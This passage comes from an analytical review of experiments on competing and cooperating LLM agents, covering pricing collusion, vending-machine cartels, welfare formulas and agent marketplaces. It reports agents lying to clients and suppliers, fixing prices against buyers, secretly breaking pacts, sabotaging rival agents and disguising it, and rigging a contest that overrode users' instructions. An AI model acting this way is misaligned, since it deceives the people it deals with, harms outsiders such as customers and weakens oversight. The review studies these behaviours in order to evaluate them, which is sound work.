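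*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests rivalry more directly, because it changed only the prompt and left the models as they were. Four leading models of the time discussed a task together, either normally or after reading that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. When the task was to write a persuasive essay, competition reduced their factual accuracy from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised a score for boasting, insults, alarmism and flattery from 0.27 to 1.18. On search questions with a definite answer, accuracy fell much less, from 24% to 20%.

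Ma and colleagues then added a judge that commented on the quality of each proposal after every round. In the essay task, bad behaviour fell to 0.71 and factual accuracy recovered to 0.36. On the search questions, however, the share of correct answers halved to 10%, perhaps because the judge's comments discouraged guesses that sometimes led to the right answer. The prompt combined a contest with a threat of removal, so it isn't clear which of the two made the models behave worse.

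### Lying to clients and competitors

Agents may also learn to deceive without further training, by revising their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client saw only what the agents said. After reflecting on its results and rewriting its strategy, the model Qwen3-Max won 56% of its bids, up from 12%, and a larger share of its statements were deceptive.

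Ying and colleagues' experiment shows that a client who can't check claims may reward an agent for making better false ones. The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that competition makes deception emerge as a stable strategy, because the agents had lied from the start and revised their strategies only once. Without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of single-round bids. Qwen's jump in success also comes from a version of the experiment that explicitly allowed deception.

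Competing agents were more honest in a longer simulation. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions did not mention honesty. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About two thirds of these contained false factual claims, and the rest included manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices.

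An agent was more likely to send such an email if it was short of stock or had recently received one from the same competitor. Falling revenue made no detectable difference. More capable models were no more or less honest than weaker ones, and didn't single out weaker competitors.

It is unclear how much of this dishonesty was caused by competition, because Li and colleagues have no comparable rate for agents that email each other without competing. Many of the false claims may have been careless. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted records that the agents could have checked. Among the misaligned emails with reasoning summaries, only 15% had summaries that confirmed a bad intention. The summaries were incomplete, so the true share may be higher.

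The same 12 models made an average profit of $3,076 when they ran a business alone and $1,447 when they had competitors. Competition left the owners worse off, but that doesn't establish that welfare fell. If the agents earned less because they charged less, their customers gained some or all of the difference. Li and colleagues did not measure customers' gains, so we can't tell from this comparison whether competition helped buyers through lower prices or helped nobody.

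### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also end up competing when nobody has rewarded them for winning. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic placed three copies of a model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use at a time, and the agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

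All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
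| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

The newest model tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, though Anthropic's text gives no exact shares. The improvement is large, but the 98% includes some episodes with fighting, in which one Mythos 5 agent locked the others out and later lifted the lockout.

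The agents reached some of their truces by apologising, cleaning up the damage, explaining the conflict and asking a human to step in. This helped the three users, who could then have found out that their instructions clashed and decided what to do.

In several other episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The agent using Rust had privately reasoned that Rust would probably win, and it looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others. The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

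The instructions were incompatible, so at least two users would be disappointed however the conflict ended. The contest was a poor way to settle it because the result didn't depend on how much each user stood to gain. Suppose that getting the program in their preferred language is worth 10 points to the first user, 4 to the second and 1 to the third. If the third user's version is the fastest, the agents will agree on an outcome worth 1 point in total when 10 were available. Anthropic counts this as a truce, just as it does when the agents hand the conflict over to their users.

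*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, recommends rules that the agents cannot negotiate away, covering who may change a goal, who can stop the work and who decides whether it is finished. It also warns against reading the 98% as a forecast. Anthropic deliberately gave the agents conflicting tasks and full control over the shared machine, and both conditions would rarely hold in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe the case or say how common such conflicts are.

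### Who pays for winning?

In these experiments, competition tends to make outcomes worse when an agent gains by winning and the harm falls on someone else. Good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. For example, two sellers compete for a customer worth 10 points in profit. If both are honest, each has a 50% chance of making the sale and earns 5 points on average. If only one exaggerates, its chance rises to 56%, so it earns 5.6 on average and the honest seller earns 4.4. If both exaggerate, each earns 5 again, but the customer is 2 points worse off because the product is not what she expected.

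Each seller gains 0.6 by exaggerating, whatever the other does. When both exaggerate, they gain nothing overall, and the whole loss falls on the customer. Comparing the sellers' profits would therefore show no difference between the honest market and the dishonest one. A seller without a rival may have the same incentive if exaggeration attracts people who would otherwise buy nothing. Competition adds a further incentive, because an honest seller loses business to a dishonest one.

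The solution is to penalize the seller for the harm. If an exaggerating seller has a 10% chance of getting caught and then pays a fine of 10, exaggerating loses 1 point on average and gains only 0.6. Refunds and reviews can have the same effect if customers discover the problem in time. This is also why competition worked for the doctor, who would have dropped a dishonest model, and why competition for users lowered welfare in CoopEval only when no rule made cooperation worthwhile. Some such limits already exist for AI training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune an OpenAI model on election content, the company's system blocked the training, but it allowed the same training for sales and social media.

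The harm can also fall on the other competitors. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Each tried to improve its chances by asking up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A limit on requests per agent would probably have left all of them better off.

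Price wars are harder to judge because they hurt sellers and help buyers, at least at first. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated market, firms run by language models undercut each other until the market collapsed. An agent trained to keep the market stable prevented some of this damage and also helped competitors without such training. Buyers may benefit too if the market would otherwise lose all its sellers. But a firm that stops its rivals from cutting prices can also keep prices too high. *Agent Bazaar* combines stability, honesty, welfare and profit in a single score, so a good score alone doesn't show that buyers gained.

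## When does cooperation among AI agents harm everyone else?

Sellers lose money in a price war, so they have a reason to agree to end it. Their customers then pay higher prices and have no say in the agreement. AI agents that set prices may make such deals without being told to, and researchers who measure only the agents' payoffs will count these deals as successes.

### How a score gets the sign wrong

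Suppose buyers want 20 − *p* units of a product at a price of *p*, and each unit costs the sellers 10. Competition pushes the price down to 10, and buyers take 10 units. They would have paid between 10 and 20 per unit, or 15 on average, so they save an average of 5 per unit. Their consumer surplus is 10 × 5 = 50, and the sellers make no profit.

Now the sellers agree to charge 15. Buyers take only 5 units and save 2.5 on each.

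| | Price of 10 | Price of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 25 |
| Consumer surplus | 50 | 12.5 |
| **Total** | **50** | **37.5** |

Of the 37.5 points that buyers lose, the sellers gain 25. The other 12.5 benefit no one, because five buyers who valued a unit at more than it cost to supply no longer buy one.

If a benchmark counts only the sellers, cooperation appears to improve welfare because their combined payoff rises from 0 to 25. Changing the welfare function doesn't correct this. If there are two sellers, each one's payoff rises from 0 to 12.5, so the sum, the minimum and the product all rise. CoopEval has no bystanders, so it would also leave out the harm to everyone else.

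Making the agents prosocial doesn't help either if they care only about each other. Agents that maximise the sellers' joint profit will set a price of 15. If they maximise joint profit plus *w* times the buyers' surplus, the best price is (30 − 20*w*) / (2 − *w*), which is 15 when *w* is 0, 13.33 when *w* is ½, and 10 when *w* is 1. Agents that give buyers half as much weight as sellers would therefore still take away more than half of the buyers' surplus.

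### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating, as long as they see each other's prices and compete repeatedly. Suppose two sellers both charge 15 and earn 12.5 each per period. If one cuts its price to 14, it takes the whole market, sells 6 units and earns 24. If the other then drops its price to 10, neither earns anything. The first seller gains 11.5 once from its price cut, but even one period of retaliation costs it 12.5. The same threat made repetition sustain cooperation in CoopEval, but here buyers, who are not players in the game, pay for the cooperation through higher prices.

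If the rival matches the cut immediately, the seller who cut its price gains nothing, because the two sellers then share 6 units and earn 12 each. Quick price matching can look like strong competition to a shopper.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to estimate how much profit each price will eventually bring, given the sellers' recent prices. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for several periods, then gradually returned to the old level.

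Economists call it *algorithmic collusion* when learning programs arrive at prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. The definition does not require an agreement, which matters because competition law is mostly aimed at agreements.

Many economists doubted that pricing programs would collude outside a laboratory. Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period before they can price well, and a competitor who knows how they work can easily exploit them.

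### Language models set the prices

LLMs are already trained, so the first of these doubts doesn't apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set one firm's price for 300 periods. It knew its own cost, could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer. The researchers told them to seek the highest long-run profit but didn't mention avoiding price wars or punishing a rival.

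The demand formula in the paper makes it possible to calculate what is at stake for buyers. These are the values per period when each unit costs 1:

| | Competitive price (1.47) | Monopoly price (1.93) |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' profit | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Consumer surplus | 71.5 | 32.7 |
| **Total** | **116.1** | **100.2** |

The competitive price here is the single-period Nash equilibrium price. It is above cost because the two products differ slightly, so some buyers stay with a firm that charges a little more.

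Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profit. In the other, they encouraged it to experiment and mentioned that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, the firms' joint profit came close to the monopoly level, and their prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. At the monopoly price, buyers would lose more than half of their surplus.

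Neither prompt looks suspicious, which makes the difference between them awkward for regulators. The second prompt added no new information, since agents given the first prompt could also state, when asked, that undercutting brings more sales.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues read the agents' notes, which contained 239 sentences about price wars. An automatic comparison of meaning rated 221 of these as closer to wanting to avoid a price war than to wanting to start one. The researchers then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and resumed the run. The agent set substantially higher prices than before. This is better evidence than the notes alone because it shows that such a thought can change what the agent does. But concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since fewer than 0.3% of the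 sentences in the notes mentioned them.

The agents also responded to each other much as the Q-learning programs had. On average, a price cut by one led to lower prices from the other for several periods, and a price rise led to higher ones.

The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the GPT-4 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting and again finds prices above the competitive level. The result also held with random noise, unequal demand and firms that used different pricing algorithms. In another experiment, the agents bid in auctions, where collusion means bidding too little, which harms the seller.

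### What German petrol stations show

Companies were using pricing software long before LLM agents. By 2016, researchers had found automatic repricing widespread on Amazon's marketplace, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). The best-known evidence that algorithmic pricing software can raise prices comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu's study of German petrol stations, which began to use it widely in 2017.

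The study found that profit margins rose after a station adopted the software, but only if it had competitors nearby. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose only when both adopted it. The increase was 28%, according to an early version of the study from 2020, and took about a year to appear.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software just predicts demand better, because a station without competitors should then have gained as well. It fits the idea that the programs learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. They also couldn't inspect the programs, so they could not directly observe any threats or punishments.

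The study provides good evidence about pricing software in a real market but little about LLM agents, which did not set these prices. No comparable field study of LLM agents appears to exist yet. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That study covers AI pricing in general, and markups can grow without collusion if costs fall or firms get better at charging each customer what they will pay.

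### Agents with a private channel

In Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, between three and eight agents sold goods in a pricing game. Each tried to maximise its own profit and paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents could talk over a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

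Accepting the offer to divide up niches would hurt buyers as much as a minimum price would. Suppose there are two products, each with the demand curve above, and each seller takes one. Each seller will then charge 15 without any agreement about prices. *Institutional AI* cites a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market in this way without communicating directly.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication and reports that the agents still colluded, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This result is less convincing, because identical sellers in a fully competitive market would also end up with identical prices, just above 10. Collusion would raise prices further above 10, but Anthropic's short account gives neither the prices nor the number of runs. The experiment by Fish and colleagues is stronger evidence that agents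 can collude without communicating directly, because it compares prices with a competitive benchmark.

The agents may also have agreed easily because they were so alike, as when Anthropic's agents all defected at the same moment in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has watched different models form cartels over a longer period. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Under the instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so customers affect the score only as a source of income.

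In February 2026, a cartel organised by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between three later models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, but it still finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

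In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. It is therefore unclear whether it would behave better with real customers or find another excuse.

The July 2026 games, between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, attracted the most attention because the agents kept breaking their cartel agreements. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 per drink and then sold at $2.14. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir*, describes a game in which Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year, secretly broke it after 12 days, and admitted this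 a week later. Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

Opus 5 also tried to enforce its cartels. It offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to its retail prices. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the offer and reported it to the simulated management. Opus 5 once suggested dividing the market by product line, reasoning that this would not be anti-competitive, but the two-product example shows why it would be.

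In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5's average of $11,182 is from the version in which each model runs its machine alone. Opus 5 had no rivals in that version, so the money can't have come from cartels. Some news reports still give the impression that these tactics earned Opus 5 its money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), for example, says that it finished the competition with that average.

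Buyers benefit when sellers break an agreement to fix prices, but agents that do so would score lower on a benchmark that rewards keeping promises. In the example at the start of this section, a seller who cheats on the agreed price of 15 and charges 14 raises the buyers' surplus from 12.5 to 18 and total surplus from 37.5 to 42. This is no reason to want agents that lie, because an agent that deceives its partners in a cartel may deceive its customers too. Opus 5 also lied to a supplier about a faulty delivery to get 72 free items.

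According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Under the same rules, the next generation of models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7) didn't collude. Opus 5.5 considered it roughly thirty times in four games but decided against it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, so a model can be good at making money without fixing prices. All three still lied to suppliers, and Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused refunds to customers.

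This is encouraging, but Andon Labs illustrates misconduct mainly with the models' emails, notes and reasoning. The agents in Fish and colleagues' study couldn't write emails, so emails could not have revealed collusion among them. Ruling out silent collusion in the September games would require comparing the machines' prices with what competing sellers would charge.

### Cooperation that helps outsiders

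It would be a mistake to conclude that agents from different companies should never cooperate. Suppose the sellers in the example agree on a common technical standard, which lowers the cost of each unit from 10 to 8. What happens to buyers depends on whether the sellers go on competing on price:

| | Price | Sellers' profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
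| Fix prices | 15 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Share a standard, compete on price | 8 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Share a standard and fix prices | 14 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

A score that counts only sellers ranks the last row first and shows no benefit from the third row, which is the best for buyers and for the total. The total also has a weakness, because it ranks the last row above no cooperation even though buyers lose 32 points. Someone who cares about buyers therefore needs to see buyer surplus separately, even in a study that counts everybody.

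Cooperation on safety, like the shared standard, can benefit outsiders. If one vending operator's agent discovers a contaminated batch of drinks and warns its rivals, people who have never heard of the companies benefit. Outsiders also benefit from the work of the 45 agents that Anthropic ran on open-source software if the maintainers fix the flaws the agents found.

Those agents coordinated through a shared forum. Anthropic also suggests a forum as a possible remedy when agents flood a job queue with requests, because the agents could use it to agree on common rules. But a forum also gives sellers' agents a channel for agreeing on prices. Banning such channels would prevent the useful cooperation, and it would not reliably stop the harmful kind if agents can collude by watching each other's prices.

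Outsiders can also be harmed when no competitors cooperate. *Institutional AI* cites research in which a platform and its sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of LLM shopping agents and left consumers worse off. An experimenter who looked only for cartels between sellers would miss this harm.

### Telling the two apart

A test can distinguish harmful from useful cooperation if it has outsiders in it and records what happens to them. In a pricing game, this means giving buyers a demand curve, as Fish and colleagues did, and reporting consumer surplus next to profit. (Workers, suppliers and neighbours may belong on the list as well, as a later section discusses.)

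The experimenter also needs to know what would have happened without cooperation. Calvano and colleagues scored sellers' profit on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. In the simple example, a price of 12 brings a profit of 16 out of a possible 25, for a score of 0.64, and buyers lose 18 of their 50 points. A profit index measures how well the sellers are colluding, so it can't replace a direct measure of buyers' losses.

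High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an agent may just be bad at setting prices. One check is to run the same agents in a market that they are told will last a single period, so that nobody can punish a price cut. If prices fall to the competitive level, the prospect of future dealings was probably keeping them high. If they stay high, the agents may not understand the market. The experimenter can also rewind a simulation, force one agent to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate. A rival that lowers its price and keeps it low may just be competing, while one that punishes the cut with low prices for a few periods and then returns to the old price is behaving like a member of a cartel.

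Finally, the agents should face a case where cooperation helps outsiders, such as warning a rival about a contaminated batch of drinks. An agent that refuses all contact with competitors would pass a test for price-fixing but fail this one. Opus 5.5 has turned down about thirty opportunities to collude, but nobody has reported whether it would give a rival such a warning.

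## Who decides what counts as welfare, and do the people affected agree?

Even a pricing experiment that counts buyers as well as sellers needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's. Sometimes the experiment's designer picks a formula, and sometimes the people affected vote. If nobody chooses, the weighting depends on the model's own tendencies.

### A formula chosen by the designer

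In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, earning 10 to 30 coins per house depending on their skill. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The agents learn by trial and error to earn coins without working too hard, while the planner learns to raise social welfare.

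In one version, social welfare meant equality times productivity. Productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality is 1 minus a Gini coefficient, rescaled so that the lowest possible score is 0. This looks like an even compromise, but the formula leans heavily towards the poor. With four agents, some algebra turns it into

2 × lowest income + 4/3 × second lowest + 2/3 × third lowest + 0 × highest.

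Under this formula, an extra coin for the richest agent adds nothing to the score, because the rise in productivity and the fall in equality cancel out exactly. Of the three designs used earlier to compare welfare functions, A (payoffs of 9, 9, 9, 9) scores 36, B (30, 8, 4, 2) scores 14.7 and C (16, 12, 8, 6) scores 30.7. The equal design, A, scores highest despite having the lowest total payoff.

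The planner's score also ignores effort, even though the agents dislike work, because it counts only coins. A tax that made everybody work twice as long for slightly more coins would count as an improvement if equality stayed the same.

In the first version of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than in an economy without taxes. In the 2022 version with four agents, equality times productivity was over 12% higher than under economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes.

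Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, an average of the agents' own payoffs (which do subtract effort) that gave more weight to agents with low incomes. Saez's tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal income tax on this objective, but the federal tax often came out ahead on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. A government that used the simulation to choose between these two taxes could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the objective, which its citizens had probably never seen.

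Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy, but the measure they chose is still in use. *TaxAgent* (2025), which uses a language model as the tax planner, also evaluates taxes by equality and productivity.

### A vote by the people affected

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote instead. Groups of four played a version of the Public Goods game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received the same number as each other, between 2 and 10. Each player put some coins into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

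Suppose the rich player puts in 4 of her 10 coins, and the others, who have 2 coins each, put in both. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16. These are the payments under three rules that people might consider fair:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4 | 4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to the coins a player put in | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of her own coins a player put in | 1.9 | 4.7 |

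Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player puts in 4 coins and gets back 1.9. This helps explain why rich players held back under that rule when the others had much less, which left a smaller fund for everybody.

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. They then trained an AI system to win as many votes as possible from these virtual players. The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

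New players then tried the AI's rule and one of the others for ten rounds each and voted on which to play again. A rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference. The AI's rule won 513 of 776 votes (66%) against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 (61%) against the libertarian rule and 951 of 1,744 (55%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, it got 47% against the liberal egalitarian rule, too small a difference to show which rule players preferred. The AI's rule also won 62% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

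A vote like this is a good way to find out what people want, because the voters had lived under both rules and had money at stake. The researchers didn't have to decide what was fair or compare one person's points with another's.

But voting avoids that problem by ignoring how much each person gains or loses. A new rule that gives three players 1 extra coin each and takes 10 from the fourth can win by three votes to one, although it leaves the group 7 coins worse off. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest building protections into the AI's objective.

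In the game, the rich minority could protect itself by refusing to contribute. A second AI system, trained with virtual players that acted only to raise their own earnings, learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. The rich players soon stopped contributing, so the poorer ones lost out too, and real people preferred the first AI's rule by 421 votes to 315. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as patients with a rare disease, would not have this protection.

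Nobody outside the game had a vote either. Two sellers who voted on whether to fix prices would probably agree unanimously.

### The model's own leanings

If an organisation asks a language model to hand out work or money but doesn't define a fair result, the model has to use its own standard. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what 20 models do in this situation.

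Each model assigned questions to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The 63 sequences of 50 questions came from a mathematics test and a test that requires combining facts from several sources. If a worker failed, the model could give the question to another. The model received a public rating of each worker's general ability at the start, and the results so far after each round.

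*Efficiency* is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on how much text the workers wrote. *Fairness* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each worker received, because the benchmark treats a task as a job that benefits whoever gets it. The final score multiplies the two, much like the AI Economist's formula. Shi and colleagues also tested some simple rules. These are selected results:

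| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: pick the worker with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Rule: pick one of the most efficient workers | 0.250 | 122.2 | **31.2** |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.9 | **30.1** |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2nd) | 0.531 | 59.4 | **29.0** |
| Kimi-K2 (3rd) | 0.637 | 47.6 | **28.5** |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | **27.6** |
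| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 0.525 | 48.2 | **24.2** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.444 | 46.8 | **18.7** |
| GPT-5 High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | **18.0** |

(The scores are not exactly the product of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over many sequences.)

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first place on Arena, a popular chatbot ranking, so being good at conversation did not make a model good at this task. Shi and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026, but the models in the table date from 2025.

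Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put total output ahead of equality, but the results support only the weaker claim that every model shared out the tasks less equally and more efficiently than random choice did. Picking one of the most efficient workers each time gave an efficiency of 122, and no model got above 70. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. GPT-5 came last, and a preference for efficiency can't explain why, because it did worse than DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both fairness and efficiency. Shi and colleagues also found that the leading chatbots tended to rely on the workers' initial ratings over their actual results, which is a mistake and not a moral view.

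"Utilitarian" is also an odd word for this behaviour. If each task benefits the worker who receives it, a utilitarian would care about the total number of tasks, not who got them. She might even prefer workers who fail, because each failure creates another task. The efficiency score measures what the organisation gets from the workers, not their welfare.

How much models favor fairness is also easy to change. When Shi and colleagues threatened models with a penalty for unequal results, fairness rose by 0.08 on average and efficiency fell by about 6 points. When they limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

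A model may have no settled view of welfare. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (2026), Becquey, Cousins and colleagues had four models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different ways to distribute disaster relief. The researchers used each answer to narrow down how much weight the model gave to the worst-off group. When the search started from the view that only total harm matters, all the models ended up close to that view. They tended to end up more egalitarian when it started from the view that only the worst-off group matters.

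The format of a question can also change which division of goods a model chooses. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide objects among people who valued them differently, using problems from an earlier study with human subjects. People often chose the division that left everyone about equally well off. The models rarely did so unless that division had another advantage, such as leaving nobody envious of another person's share. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a list of possible divisions, they consistently chose the most equal one.

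*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the choices of one model, Gemma, showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people's do. The test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Gemma accepted almost any offer but tended not to keep an unfair share for itself. Its choices therefore implied more guilt than envy, while people's choices usually imply the opposite.

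### Do people notice a worse deal?

Researchers can also ask people how well an agent served them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them, and the company compared the employees' answers with the deals they got.

In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Everyone received $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the volunteers.

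Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't know which until they had answered questions about all four. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and swapped them.

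Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, when the median price was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, so having Haiku instead of Opus would cost them roughly $14 in worse prices, in addition to the missed deals.

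The survey showed hardly any of this. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Satisfaction on a seven-point scale was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked those with Haiku higher.

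Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. This may well be true, but the nearly identical fairness ratings are weaker evidence for it than they appear. If half of the deals were very unfair to one side and half to the other, the average rating would still be 4. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a strong agent's advantage would shift ratings one way when it sold and the other way when it bought, and these shifts could cancel out in the average.

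The ranking avoids this problem, but 28 people are too few to reliably detect a modest preference. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. If 61% of people prefer the stronger model's results, as in this sample, a study would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The experiment therefore shows that the difference wasn't obvious to participants, but not that people can't tell. The difference might be even less obvious in ordinary life, where people don't see what another agent would have got them.

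The prices are also a limited measure of welfare. If a seller gets $2.68 more, the buyer pays that much more, and the two amounts cancel in a utilitarian sum. A better agent for one person can therefore leave the group no better off. The group loses when a worthwhile deal doesn't happen, and the size of the loss depends on how much more the buyer valued the item than the seller did. Anthropic asked about both valuations in the interviews, so a follow-up could use the answers to estimate people's gains directly.

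Some things that mattered to the participants didn't show up in prices. One person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which could be a poor purchase even at a good price. Another agent arranged for a colleague to spend a free day with its owner's dog, which would add nothing to a total of sales. A third participant asked for gentle bargaining because the other traders were coworkers and it was important to seem nice, so selling something for $3 less may have been worthwhile for that person.

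### Why one measure is not enough

Anyone can inspect a welfare formula and find, for example, that it gives no weight to the richest person. A formula can also include people who can't vote and aren't surveyed, such as the customers of two colluding sellers. But whoever writes it decides whose gains matter, and can easily do so by accident.

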